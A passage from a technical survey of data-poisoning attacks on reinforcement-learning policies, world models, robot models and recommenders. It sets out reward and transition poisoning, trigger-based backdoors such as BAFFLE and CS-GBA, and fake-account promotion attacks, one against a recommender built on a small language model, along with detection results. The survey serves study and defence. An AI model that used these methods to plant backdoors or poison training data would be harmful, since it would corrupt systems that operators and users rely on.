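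Shaping also changes all four rewards by 1, so by the attacker's measure it is as large a change as the attack. An operator who knew only the total size of the changes to a log could not tell whether those changes had altered the policy.

### What the attack costs

Ma and colleagues proved lower and upper bounds on the cost. Both depend on a quantity Δ, which measures how bad the target policy looks in the clean log. For each state, take the Q value of the best alternative to the target action, subtract the target action's own Q value and add the margin ε. Δ is the largest result over all states, or zero if none is positive. For a log of T records in which the rarest combination of state and action appears *n* times,

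½(1 − γ)Δ√n ≤ cost ≤ ½(1 + γ)Δ√T.

In the two-state example, Δ = 10 − 9 + 1 = 2, *n* = 1 and T = 4. The bounds are 0.1 and 3.8, and the true cost is 2. With γ = 0.9 the upper bound is always at least 19 times the lower one, and with γ = 0.99 at least 199 times. The bounds are therefore too far apart to estimate the cost well, but they do show what it depends on.

Planting a target policy that is nearly as good as the best one takes only a small change to the rewards, since both bounds are proportional to Δ. The attacker can calculate Δ from the clean log. If an operator collects four times as many records of every kind, the required change doubles by this measure, but the average change per record stays the same. The lower bound also depends on the rarest combination of state and action, so it guarantees little if the log has poor *coverage*, meaning few records of some actions in some states.

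### Which policies an attacker can plant

Ma and colleagues proved that an attacker can make the tabular learner adopt any target policy by changing the logged rewards, as long as the log contains every action in every state at least once. A news recommender, by contrast, is safe from reward changes when its log contains nothing relevant to the target reader.

The proof shows how to construct the attack. The attacker records a reward of (1 − γ)ε for every target action and −γε for every other action. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, these are 0.1 and −0.9. Every state is then worth 1 under the target policy, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1, while any other action is worth −0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0. Where each action leads doesn't matter, because all the states are worth the same. This attack changes the rewards more than necessary. In the two-state example, the change would be about 2.69, when 2 is enough.

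The recipe uses negative rewards, which would be invalid in a click log, but an attacker limited to 0 and 1 could still plant any policy. If the attacker records 1 for every target action and 0 for every other action, then with γ = 0.9, following the target policy is worth 10 from any state, and departing from it once is worth 9. However, the attacker may have to rewrite a large part of the log.

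Other learners can represent fewer policies. Engineers often control vehicles and machines with a linear-quadratic regulator, whose states and actions are lists of continuous quantities such as positions and forces. It assumes that the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise, and that the loss (the reward with its sign reversed) is a quadratic function of that state and action. Under these assumptions, the best action is always K*s* + *k*, where *s* is the state, K is a table of multipliers and *k* is a constant offset. An attacker who changes the rewards therefore cannot make the controller learn a policy of any other form.

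Even some linear policies are impossible to plant, because the learner fits only losses that penalise large actions and that do not fall without limit as the state grows. Suppose a single number describes the state, and the next state is the current one plus the action. The best controller then always has a K between −1 and 0, so it moves the state part of the way towards some resting point at each step. An attacker can choose the resting point by changing *k*, but cannot make the controller move the state away from it. Ma and colleagues keep their targets feasible by having the attacker define their own loss and target the policy that minimises it.

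### Grid worlds and a vehicle

Ma and colleagues tested the attack on two grid worlds and a simulated vehicle. In the grid worlds, a tabular learner plans a route from a starting cell to an exit, and the log holds one record of every action in every cell. In the first grid, entering an ordinary cell gives a reward of −1, but entering certain cells gives −10. The attacker wants the learner to take a route through two of the −10 cells. In the second grid, the learner would go to the nearer of two exits without the attack. The attacker wants it to go to the farther one, which gives a reward of 2 instead of 1.

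The vehicle uses a linear-quadratic regulator. Its log holds 400 records from a drive with random steering. A controller trained on the clean log stops the vehicle at (0, 0), but the attacker wants it to stop near (0, 1).

All three attacks succeeded:

| Task | Size of the changes | Size of the original rewards | Ratio | Rewards changed in the sparse version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route across expensive cells | 2.64 | 21.61 | 12% | 1 |
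| Route to the farther exit | 0.38 | 11.09 | 3.4% | 12 of 124 |
| Vehicle with a new destination | 0.73 | 112.94 | 0.6% | 10 of 400 |

The last column comes from a second set of attacks, in which Ma and colleagues minimised the sum of the absolute changes instead of the sum of their squares. This tends to concentrate the changes in a few records.

In the first grid, the sparse attack changed only one reward, raising the reward for the action "go up" at the exit from 0 to 3.27. The learner stays at the exit forever and normally earns nothing more there. After the change, it could collect 3.27 at every step after it arrived, worth 32.7 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. Each step of delay reduces that value, so the learner took the shorter route despite its two penalties. One false record therefore changed decisions many steps earlier, in cells whose own records were all genuine. In a one-step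 recommender, a false click affects only what the system infers about the current reader.

An operator could have caught that edit, since 3.27 is more than any genuine reward in the grid. The squared version would have been harder to find by checking for out-of-range values, although its largest change, 2.139, was also at the exit. Its other changes raised rewards along the attacker's route and lowered them along the original one, and were larger near the start, where discounting has less effect.

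The vehicle attack needed the smallest changes relative to the original rewards. The typical change per record was about 0.04, while a typical reward was between 5 and 6 in size. One reason may be that the regulator fits all 400 rewards with a single formula with only 18 adjustable numbers, so many tiny changes in a consistent pattern can add up. The target was also modest, since the multipliers in K hardly differed between the clean and the poisoned controllers, and the attack worked almost entirely by changing the offset *k*.

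These tests favour the attacker in some ways. The grid-world logs have one record per combination, whereas a working system would have many records of its common actions, and the attacker would have to shift their average. The vehicle's rewards also contained no noise. The results are good evidence that an attacker with full access can redirect a simple planner, but they don't realistically estimate how many edits a deployed one would require.

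### Altering where actions lead

An attacker could also falsify the recorded next states instead of the rewards, so that the learner misjudges where its actions lead. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, studied changes to transition probabilities and noted that their results also apply to learners trained on a log. They suggest that such changes are more natural than changing rewards in some applications, such as managing inventory, where supply and demand determine the next state.

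Changing transitions is harder than changing rewards. The optimisation problem is no longer convex in general, and it may have no solution. For example, if every action in every state earns the same reward, all policies are equally good wherever the actions lead. In a simulation with four states, Rakhsha and colleagues could always reach the target policy by changing rewards, but not by changing transitions once they required a margin above 0.85. In an extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), they found that changing both together required less total change.

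*Policy Poisoning in Batch Learning for Linear Quadratic Control Systems* (King, Do and Chen, 2023) applies a similar idea to stored sensor readings. The attacker alters only the recorded states, and the controller learns a policy very close to the attacker's target.

### When a live attack is cheap

An attacker who edits a stored log does so once per training run, but one who alters rewards as they arrive has to keep up the attack for as long as the learner keeps acting. Such an attack is practical only if fewer and fewer changes are needed over time. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for whether this is the case.

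The result covers linear Markov decision processes, which include tabular processes as a special case. A list of *d* numbers, φ(s, a), describes each combination of state and action. The expected reward at step *h* is φ(s, a)ᵀθₕ, where θₕ is a list of weights, and the transition probabilities are also linear in φ(s, a). The learner plays *T* episodes of *H* steps each. After every step the attacker sees the state, the action and the true reward, and can replace the reward before the learner receives it.

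Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call a process attackable if the total change can grow more slowly than T while the learner follows the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes. This must hold for every "no-regret" learner, meaning one whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero over time.

The test is a convex program. It looks for altered reward weights θ†ₕ that make the gap ε as large as possible, subject to three constraints:

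1. Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε for every other action *a*. With the altered rewards, the target action has to beat every alternative by at least ε.
2. φ(s, π†(s))ᵀθ†ₕ = φ(s, π†(s))ᵀθₕ. The target action has to keep its true reward.
3. ‖θ†ₕ‖ ≤ √d. The altered weights have to stay within the size that the model allows.

The first two constraints apply at every step and in every state that the target policy visits. The process is attackable if and only if the largest possible gap, ε*, is greater than zero.

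If ε* is positive, the program's solution also provides the attack. Because of the second constraint, the attacker changes a reward only when the learner departs from the target policy, and the learner then appears to lose at least ε* with each departure. A learner whose total shortfall is R can therefore depart at most about R/ε* times. If R grows with the square root of T, then going from 10,000 episodes to a million multiplies the total change the attacker must make to the rewards by about 10 instead of 100.

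If ε* is zero or negative, no such weights exist, and a successful attack needs a total change that grows in proportion to T, even against LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm with no defence against poisoning. The proof for a negative gap is by contradiction. If an attack succeeded with a total change that grew more slowly than T, the learner's estimates would supply weights that satisfy the program with a gap of at least zero. For a gap of exactly zero, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a shorter argument that considers only attacks of the kind the program describes.

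They call this protection intrinsic robustness because it comes from the environment, not the learning algorithm. It applies to one target policy at a time, so a system robust against one target may be easy to steer towards another. When each episode has a single step, the test reduces to the known condition for recommenders whose articles share one list of weights.

The attacker described so far knows the environment. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also designed a two-stage attack for an attacker who has to estimate it. Under several further assumptions, the amount of tampering this attack needs grows roughly with the number of episodes to the power 3/4, so 100 times as many episodes need about 32 times as much tampering. If this attack fails its checks, a different one might still work.

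### Testing the prediction

Few realistic tasks are exactly linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used a neural-network method called CTRL to learn linear descriptions of standard test environments. For each environment, they trained a target policy that conflicts with the normal goal: running backwards in Half-Cheetah (a simulated two-legged runner), climbing the wrong hill in Mountain-Car, and holding the pole out sideways instead of upright in Pendulum. They then collected 100 descriptions of each environment that the program classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust, and attacked each description for up to 20,000 episodes.

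They judged the outcome in two ways. One check fitted a straight line to the attacker's running total over the early part of the run and tested whether the later total fell below it. The other looked at whether the learner ended up behaving as the attacker wanted. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each check agreed with the program's prediction:

| Environment | Vulnerable: cost levelled off | Vulnerable: target behaviour learned | Robust: cost kept rising | Robust: target behaviour not learned |
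|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Mountain-Car | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The predictions were accurate, though the attacker still obtained the target behaviour in 7% to 12% of the cases the program classed as robust. It is less clear what "robust" means for the original environment, because CTRL's training is partly random and the same environment produced both vulnerable and robust descriptions. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee may not extend to the original environment. They also used early stopping and hand-tuned settings to obtain enough descriptions of each class. Some robust descriptions may therefore have been so poorly trained that a learner would have struggled to learn any complicated behaviour from them, including the attacker's.

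A separate test on artificial linear processes measured how errors in the inputs affect the verdict. When ε* was more than 0.1 from zero, the verdict stayed the same at least 98% of the time, even with the largest errors in the reward weights. When ε* was closer to zero, that figure fell to 60%. Even small errors in the descriptions φ often reversed the verdict, which is a serious limitation for an operator who has to learn φ from data.

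### What carries over to a stored log

The theorem does not directly cover an attacker who rewrites a log before a training run. That attacker has no reason to leave the target action's rewards unchanged, so the second constraint no longer applies.

In the two-state example, suppose the attacker can enter only rewards between 0 and 1. A live attacker who leaves "move" at its true reward of 0 can lower "stay" only to 0, which produces a tie. To break the tie, they would have to go on raising rewards for "move" indefinitely. An intruder with access to the log swaps the four rewards once and gets a margin of 1.

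If the attacker can enter any number, both attacks work, but the best choice of changes differs. The live attacker lowers "stay" from 1 to −1 and leaves "move" alone. In the stored log, the same changes would have a combined size of √8, or about 2.83, compared with 2 for the swap. Rakhsha and colleagues found this trade-off in simulations of attacks that were free to change the target actions' rewards. These attacks could need much smaller changes when the learner trained once on a poisoned environment, but against a learner that kept collecting rewards, the total change grew in proportion to time.

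The first constraint still applies to a stored log if the learner estimates reward as a linear function of each action's description, because some set of weights has to make the target action best. Suppose there is one step and three actions, with descriptions (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, 1). The third description is the average of the other two, so the third action's estimated reward is always the average of theirs. It can't be higher than both, so no edit to the rewards, live or in the log, can make the third action strictly best.

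An operator could therefore use the program without its second constraint as a rough test of which policies an attacker could plant in a single retraining cycle. This test would rule out fewer targets than the original. The second constraint matters again if the attacker wants the policy to last for many cycles, because each new log adds genuine rewards for the target actions.

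## Poisoned logs and neural-network policies

An attacker can calculate exactly which policy a tabular learner will derive from an altered log, but not which policy a neural network will learn. Training sets the network's weights through a long series of small adjustments, each of which depends on the ones before it. The attacker would have to retrain the network to find out exactly what a set of changes would do, and a log of a million records allows too many possible sets to test them all.

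*UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a further difficulty for attackers in offline reinforcement learning. An image classifier learns from a fixed label for each picture, so an attacker can work out in advance how a different label would affect training. For a network that estimates Q values, the target for each record is the logged reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The network estimates that value too, so the target keeps changing during training.

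Attackers settle for an approximation. They typically train their own network on the log, use it to estimate which records most influence training, and apply their poisoning budget to those records.

### General damage

The usual estimate of a record's influence is its *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the network's target for the record and its current estimate:

δ = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

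Suppose the network estimates an action's Q value as 9, and the record contains a reward of 1 and a next state whose best action is worth 10. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the error δ is 1. Training reduces ½δ², so each record changes the weights in proportion to its δ. A record with an error of 10 therefore changes them about ten times as much as one with an error of 1, if Q is equally sensitive to the weights in both cases.

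Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a rule for dividing the budget. If εᵢ is the size of the change to record *i*, the attacker should

maximise Σ|δᵢ|εᵢ subject to Σεᵢ² ≤ C,

where C is the total budget. The solution makes each change proportional to the record's error. In a log of 100 records where one has an error of 10 and the rest have errors of 1, this scores about 29% more than changing every record by the same amount.

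The derivation leaves out how records interact during training and assumes that Q is about equally sensitive to the weights everywhere, so the case for the rule rests on the experiments. These used Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk from a fixed log. The four learners (CQL, BCQ, BEAR and IQL) are all designed for offline training and, in different ways, avoid relying on actions that the log does not support. The table gives the *return*, the total reward in one run of the task, at the budget setting where the attack did most damage:

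| Learner | Clean log | Random noise | Calculated changes to random records | Calculated changes to high-error records, same limit for each | Calculated changes in proportion to error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3,718 | 3,152 | 2,129 | 929 | 681 |
| BCQ | 2,984 | 2,751 | 1,653 | 652 | 522 |
| BEAR | 2,763 | 2,526 | 1,524 | 565 | 411 |
| IQL | 1,779 | 1,746 | 1,587 | 1,291 | 1,197 |

Against CQL, choosing high-error records lowered the return by a further 1,200 points, while dividing the budget in proportion to error lowered it by only another 248. The choice of records therefore seems to matter much more than how the budget is divided. Qiu and colleagues write that their proportional rule worked best in every configuration, but in one of the seven budget settings for CQL, the equal limit did more damage (a return of 859 against 924). IQL never lost more than a third of its return.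 The paper gives results for only one of the three tasks it names, and it reports no test of evading detectors, which its abstract mentions.

An operator who tests a new policy before releasing it would be unlikely to miss an 80% drop. An attacker who wants the policy to pass that test needs a backdoor.

### Backdoors

A neural network can fit one rule for ordinary inputs and a very different rule for inputs that contain an unusual feature, called a trigger. An attacker can exploit this by adding records that combine the trigger with a harmful action and a high reward. Training on these records raises the estimated value of the harmful action when the trigger is present. The genuine records still determine behaviour on other inputs, so the policy scores normally on tests that don't include the trigger.

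Gong, Yang and colleagues (*BAFFLE*, 2022) built the first attack of this kind on offline reinforcement learning. They point out that lowering the rewards of good actions isn't enough, because the policy would then avoid those actions without necessarily choosing bad ones. A log collected by a competent policy also contains few bad actions. They therefore trained a second policy to minimize its return and took the harmful actions from that policy.

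They replaced 10% of the records in four datasets, three from simulated robots and one from simulated driving, and trained nine kinds of learner on each. The trigger was a particular set of velocity readings for the robots and a white patch covering less than 1% of the image for the car. Without the trigger, performance fell by an average of 3.4%. The next table shows what happened when the trigger appeared for 20 consecutive steps, out of 1,000 in the robot tasks and about 200 in the driving task:

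| Task | Average return without trigger | Average return with trigger | Average fall in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 2,796 | 986 | 63.2% |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,847 | 1,606 | 53.9% |
| Walker2D | 2,172 | 903 | 64.7% |
| Carla-Lane (driving) | 167 | 50 | 47.4% |

The last column averages the falls for individual learners, on a scale from a deliberately bad policy to the best clean one. The trigger had little effect on policies trained on clean data, so the backdoor caused most of the fall. Further training on clean data barely weakened the backdoor. In the robot tasks, 20 scattered appearances of the trigger did much less harm than 20 in a row, probably because a robot can recover from a single bad step.

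The averages include learners that never mastered the task. In the driving test, only three of the nine came close to the best clean return of 440. One of these was IQL, whose return fell only from 420 to 379 when the trigger appeared. Gong and colleagues conclude that no existing offline algorithm is immune, but the driving results suggest the damage can be small.

Detection also varied with the task and the learning algorithm. A method that groups records by the activity they produce inside the trained network found few of the poisoned robot records. In the driving data, it found every poisoned record with no false alarms when the learner was CQL, but it found no poisoned records when the learner was BCQ.

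Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, halved the budget to 5% and placed the poison in the records with the largest temporal-difference errors. They also changed the trigger and the harmful actions. The trigger sets one reading to a high but valid value and leaves the readings that normally move with it alone, so that each reading looks ordinary but the combination is rare. The harmful actions stay close to logged ones, because learners like CQL lower their estimates for unfamiliar actions. The table compares this attack with BAFFLE at 10%, giving the return without the trigger and then with the trigger at every tenth step:

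| Task | Learner | CS-GBA (5%) | BAFFLE (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | CQL | 3,430 → 452 | 3,402 → 1,336 |
| Walker2d | IQL | 1,429 → 141 | 1,227 → 511 |
| Walker2d | BCQ | 2,035 → 372 | 2,052 → 1,081 |
| Half-Cheetah | CQL | 4,726 → 2,873 | 4,695 → 2,944 |
| Half-Cheetah | IQL | 4,672 → 2,395 | 4,641 → 3,367 |
| Half-Cheetah | BCQ | 4,607 → 3,288 | 4,591 → 3,569 |
| Hopper | CQL | 1,941 → 33 | 951 → 29 |
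| Hopper | IQL | 1,057 → 35 | 1,006 → 37 |
| Hopper | BCQ | 2,174 → 1,139 | 2,157 → 2,043 |

The effect depended heavily on how often the trigger appeared. In the first row, a trigger at every twentieth step left the return at 3,166. The benefit of choosing high-error records also varied. With randomly chosen records, the triggered return in that row was 2,972 instead of 452, but when the trigger appeared for 20 consecutive steps, the two methods gave almost the same result (1,803 and 1,791).

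These figures are rather uncertain. For CQL on Walker2d with the trigger at every tenth step, Gong and colleagues measured a return of 2,297 under their own attack, while Zhao and colleagues measured 1,336 under the same attack. The difference of 961 is slightly larger than the gap between the two attacks in the table.

A larger budget also hurt the policy's normal performance. With a 10% budget, CS-GBA cut the triggered return on Walker2d to 213, but the normal return fell from 3,430 to 2,382. On Hopper, the normal return fell from 1,941 to 937. An operator who carefully measures normal performance therefore limits how much poison an attacker can use, even if the operator can't find any of it.

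The attack in *UBA-ORL* uses deletion requests, which privacy rules can oblige an operator to honour. The attacker contributes two batches of records with the same trigger and equally high rewards, one with harmful actions and one with normal actions. While both are in the log, the normal batch weakens the trigger's effect on the policy. The attacker then asks the operator to delete the normal batch. Deleting records can therefore make a log more dangerous for a system that retrains on user data. The normal batch did not fully conceal the attack, since for IQL on Hopper the trigger already cut the return by 26.0% before the deletion. The attack also fails if the operator deletes everything from a contributor at once.

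### Policies that imitate demonstrations

Some policies learn without rewards, by copying what a skilled demonstrator did in each situation. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, tested such policies on a simulated car-racing game. They added a small red patch to 5% of the images in which the demonstrator accelerated (2.31% of the dataset) and left every recorded action unchanged, so checking the actions would not have revealed the poisoning.

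The resulting policy accelerated in 96% of images with the patch, compared with 31% for a policy trained on clean data. Its normal score was 839, against 841 for the clean policy. In a separate test, Kalra and colleagues showed the patch up to 100 times per run. Showing it at random moments lowered the average score only from 833 to 795, but showing it only when the policy was nearly certain of some other action, such as turning in a sharp bend, lowered the average to −4,732. They tested only one game and did not test any defences.

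Making a policy carry out a whole task of the attacker's choosing is much harder than forcing one action. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The team poisoned 1% of the demonstrations so that a trigger object would make the robot do a different task from the one in the instruction. Earlier attacks, which mix the poisoned demonstrations into ordinary training, succeeded in only about 8% to 18% of attempts on average, depending on the model and the attack. Huang and colleagues' own method reached 78%, but it requires control of the training procedure, because clean and poisoned demonstrations must update separate sets of weights. An intruder who could only edit the log would not have that control.

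### Learned world models

A *world model* is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The system uses it to compare possible actions and carries out the one with the best predicted outcome. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) considers a developer who trains a world model on a large dataset and then periodically updates it on local logs. This setup is closer to a retraining cycle than those in the other studies of neural-network policies.

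The attacker changes only the recorded next states. The attacker first looks for a world model that would lead to bad plans while still making plausible predictions, then alters records so that an ordinary training update moves the developer's model towards it. In the main tests, the developer had trained the model on a million clean records and updated it on 5,000, of which the attacker could change 500.

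Returns fell by 4% to 25% in all 12 simulated tasks. In two of the tasks, random changes did more damage than the calculated ones. The losses are much smaller than those in the attacks on offline learners, partly because Hu and colleagues chose settings that made the attack harder to detect.

They tested several defences:

- *Screening the log.* A detector compared recorded next states with a clean model's predictions and added up the excess error over each sequence. On a task of pushing an object, its chance of ranking a poisoned sequence above a clean one was 86% against a crude version of the attack. Against the stealthy version it was 51%, hardly better than a coin toss.
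- *Discarding suspicious records.* A method called TRIM drops the records that fit worst and trains on the rest. On a simulated walking humanoid, it made the damage worse, with the return falling from 521 to 183. Hu and colleagues suspect that it threw away genuine records and kept poisoned ones. Scores varied widely between episodes, however, and the comparison doesn't measure variation between training runs.
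- *Adding clean data.* With the number of poisoned records fixed at 500, increasing the log from 5,000 to 25,000 records raised the humanoid's return from 521 to 679. The clean return was 866.
- *Monitoring after release.* The poisoned model's prediction error on the pushing task was about twice the clean model's, so an operator might notice it, but only after the model was in use.

A log that stores whole sequences also constrains the attacker, because each next state appears again as the current state of the following record. An attacker who keeps the two copies consistent can still do harm, but Hu and colleagues found that this made the attack weaker. Most of their tests gave the attacker full knowledge of the model. They did not test defences with a mathematical guarantee.

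Other work on world models is at an earlier stage. *TrojanWorld* (2026) describes a backdoor that an attacker plants in a world model before the developer distributes the model, so the attack does not depend on the operator's log. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) reports an attempt to use a world model to generate poisoned robot training data. In the generated scenes, objects appeared from nowhere or robots grasped them in impossible ways, and the paper presents the result only as a proof of concept.

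### How far the evidence reaches

Nearly all of these results come from simulated benchmarks, but a few come from tests on physical robots, including those in *AttackVLA* (2025). In a demonstration from *TMT* (2026), a robot told to put a carrot in a pot picked up a knife instead when an eggplant was in view. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), which includes tests on a small wheeled robot, points out that a real attacker can alter only some of what a robot senses. A printed patch can change a camera image, but the velocity readings used as triggers in BAFFLE would be harder to alter.

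The attacks on offline learners also need a lot of access. BAFFLE replaced 10% of each dataset, or between 10,000 and 200,000 records, far more than the attack on the news recommender required. Someone who publishes a dataset or controls a data pipeline could do this, but an ordinary user could not.

The main gap for self-retraining systems is that these experiments train on a fixed dataset and then stop. In a deployed system, the poisoned policy would collect the next log. General damage would appear in that log as low rewards, but a backdoor might leave no sign, because ordinary use would produce no records containing the trigger. Each time the attacker used the trigger, however, the log would record the actual harm, and training on enough of these records might weaken the backdoor. None of these studies tested this by following a policy through several retraining cycles.

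## Attacks through fake user accounts on recommenders

An attacker who cannot write to the log can still open fake accounts, and the site will record what those accounts do and train on it. This attacker can only add records. In the earlier example of articles ranked by average clicks, an intruder could put the target first by changing two records. Two fake readers who each click on the target once can do the same, because they raise it from 3 clicks in 100 displays to 5 in 102, just above the leader's average of 0.049. Pushing the leader below 0.03 is much harder. The intruder had to change 20 records, but fake readers would have to ignore the article 634 times, because they cannot remove any of its 49 genuine clicks. This is probably one reason most attacks of this kind promote an item instead of demoting its rivals.

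Most of the research concerns shops and video sites, where fake users can search for items the site doesn't display to them and so build up almost any history. In other ways the attack is harder than it was for the intruder, because the attacker doesn't know what model the site uses, sees only part of its data, and must spend money or effort on each account. The attacker also can't tell whether the fake activity has worked until the site next retrains. If the site retrains nightly, an attacker who needs 100 attempts to find good fake histories will take more than three months, and the records from failed attempts will stay in the log and affect later attempts.

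### From hand-made profiles to stand-in models

Researchers have studied fake profiles since at least 2004, under the name "shilling". These attacks usually targeted collaborative filtering, which recommends to each user what similar users liked. A fake profile gives the target item a high rating and fills the rest of its history with items that make it look like a real user's profile. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes early versions of the attack. In a random attack, the attacker picks the other items at random, and in a "bandwagon" attack, they pick popular ones.

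*PoisonRec* (Song et al., 2020) treats the attack as a reinforcement learning problem, so the attack can adapt to the recommender's responses, which a fixed strategy can't do. According to the review *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), the attacker's program injects fake activity, receives a reward signal and adjusts its strategy without knowing the recommender's model. Some later attacks use "spy users", accounts whose recommendations the attacker reads to find out whether the fake data worked. The review notes that reinforcement learning attacks need a lot of data and learn unstably. The need for data is a serious problem for a real attacker, because every attempt takes a retraining cycle.

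Attackers can avoid the wait by practising elsewhere. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020) cites the cost of training and the restricted access to real systems, and uses a simulated recommender instead. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse Attack*, built a stand-in model that estimates which items the real recommender treats as similar. The attacker's problem then has two levels, like the problem of planting a policy in a stored log:

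choose fake histories F to maximise the target's exposure under the model w*,

where w* is the stand-in model trained on S′ together with F,

and S′ is whatever genuine activity the attacker can see, such as public reviews. There is no exact solution here. The attacker generates histories, retrains the stand-in, checks the result and adjusts, then injects the final set into the real system and hopes that it responds in the same way.

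### Promoting an item to everyone

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation*, attacked recommenders that predict a user's next choice from the order of their earlier ones. Older attacks train the stand-in to rank the target above everything else, which pushes down the items that users really want and makes recommendations noticeably worse. The new attack, DDSP, instead minimises

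Σ(ŷᵤᵢ − ŷᵤₜ)²,

where ŷᵤₜ is the target's score for user *u* and ŷᵤᵢ is the score of an item *i* already in that user's top recommendations. Zhao and colleagues describe this as promoting both items. Strictly, when the target is behind, the formula raises its score and lowers the other item's, but the pressure fades as the gap closes, so the target ends up beside the user's preferred items without driving them out. DDSP also makes each fake history varied, because a generator that repeats the target produces implausible histories and links the target to fewer other items.

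The test used reviews from three Amazon product categories, with one fake user for every 100 real ones. In the Beauty data this meant about 224 fake accounts, each with about nine interactions. The stand-in model learned from 10% of the genuine interactions. When the attacks were run against SASRec, a widely used neural network for this task, the target appeared in the top ten for at most 0.03% of Beauty users with random or bandwagon profiles, and for 4.29% with DDSP.

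The result for Sports products was more striking. The poisoned SASRec put the attacker's item, one of the least popular in the catalogue, in the top ten for 5.94% of users, but it put the item the user chose next in the top ten for only 3.55%. An operator monitoring accuracy would have seen it fall from 3.68% to 3.55%, a smaller drop than random fake profiles caused. However, Zhao and colleagues promoted only one item in the tests, so how much the results depend on the choice of item is unclear.

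### Using fewer accounts

On a site with a million users, an attack that needs fake accounts equal to 1% of users requires 10,000 of them, so Mao and colleagues sought one that would work with 0.1% or 0.05%. Their method, IndirectAD, uses a second item, the "trigger", that is easier to promote to the intended audience than the target. To find it, the attacker tries one round of promotion on each candidate in a stand-in model and keeps the item for which promotion works best. The fake users then interact with both items. A recommender that learns which items go together will associate the target with the trigger, so promoting the trigger also promotes the target.

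In the main test of IndirectAD on Amazon book reviews, ten fake accounts raised the share of targeted users with the target item in their top 20 from zero to 1.14%. An earlier injection attack with the same number of accounts stayed at zero. All the percentages for books in this test are multiples of 1/1,050, which suggests that 1.14% means 12 of 1,050 targeted users, or about one for each fake account. DDSP reached three to six users per account. IndirectAD therefore has some effect at a scale where the earlier attack had none, but it doesn't seem to reach more users per account.

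On the MovieLens film ratings, chance could explain some of the gains. An attack with three fake accounts (0.1% of the users) raised the target's exposure under the neural network Mult-VAE from 6.41% to 6.72%, but a second measurement without any attack gave 7.04%. The books result is more convincing because the target's exposure was zero in both clean measurements. Promoting an item was easier when the attacker aimed at a group with similar tastes. When the attacker aimed at a random third of all users, the gain against the same book recommender was only 0.40 percentage points.

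### Promotion after a particular item

A seller may want their product to be recommended right after shoppers view a popular one. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack with this goal on a generative recommender built on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The recommender generates the next item's code piece by piece, much as a language model generates a sentence, instead of scoring every item. Each fake history contains one or two ordinary items (the prefix), then a popular trigger item, then the product being promoted (the target).

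The attacker has to decide which prefixes to use. If a prefix is Q, the benefit of using it depends on

Pr(Q) × Pr(trigger | Q) × Pr(target recommended after Q and the trigger).

The first two factors give the chance that a real user's history ends in this way, and the third is the success rate on such histories after training. The attacker can't observe any of them directly. AlignPoison estimates the first from how often the recommender lists the items in Q, and the second from how high it ranks the trigger for a user with history Q. It combines the two estimates into a score U(Q) and gives each prefix a share of the fake histories proportional to e^(U(Q)/α). With α = 0.5, a prefix that scores 1 gets about 2.7 times as many fake histories as one that scores 0.5.

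In the Amazon Industrial data, fake histories making up 0.5% of the training set raised the rate at which the target appeared in the top ten by 36.7 percentage points for histories that ended with the trigger. In one example, the history ended with a digital caliper and the target was a metal clamp. The clean model did not rank the clamp in its top 50, but the poisoned model ranked it first.

Most of the effect came from the trigger rather than the choice of prefix. At a 1% share, random histories ending in the target raised its exposure by 0.1 points. Inserting the trigger just before the target increased the gain to 43.3 points, and choosing the prefixes with AlignPoison increased it to 52.4. On office products at the same share, the choice of prefix added 0.4 points. If the shares refer to training records, 0.5% of the Industrial data is about 184 histories, which Zhang and colleagues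 divided among as many as 20 pairs of trigger and target. So few histories probably suffice because genuine users move from a popular item to many different ones, while the fake users all move to the same one.

This looks like a backdoor that ordinary shoppers set off without knowing it. The experiment doesn't fully establish that, because it measured the target's exposure only after the trigger, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that exposure may also have risen elsewhere. The recommender's accuracy on other histories stayed about the same on the two Amazon datasets and fell slightly on MicroLens, a set of short videos. These results don't rule that out, because an unwanted item can appear in many lists without changing accuracy much.

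| Study | Victim model | Data | Fake share | Change in the target's exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | SASRec | Amazon Beauty | 1% of users | 0.01% → 4.29% of users (top 10) |
| Zhao and colleagues | SASRec | Amazon Sports | 1% of users | 0.03% → 5.94% of users (top 10) |
| Zhao and colleagues | CL4SRec | Amazon Sports | 1% of users | 0.06% → 4.07% of users (top 10) |
| Mao and colleagues | WRMF | Amazon Books | 0.1% of users | 0% → 1.14% of targeted users (top 20) |
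| Mao and colleagues | WRMF | Steam games | 0.05% of users | 0% → 0.83% of targeted users (top 20) |
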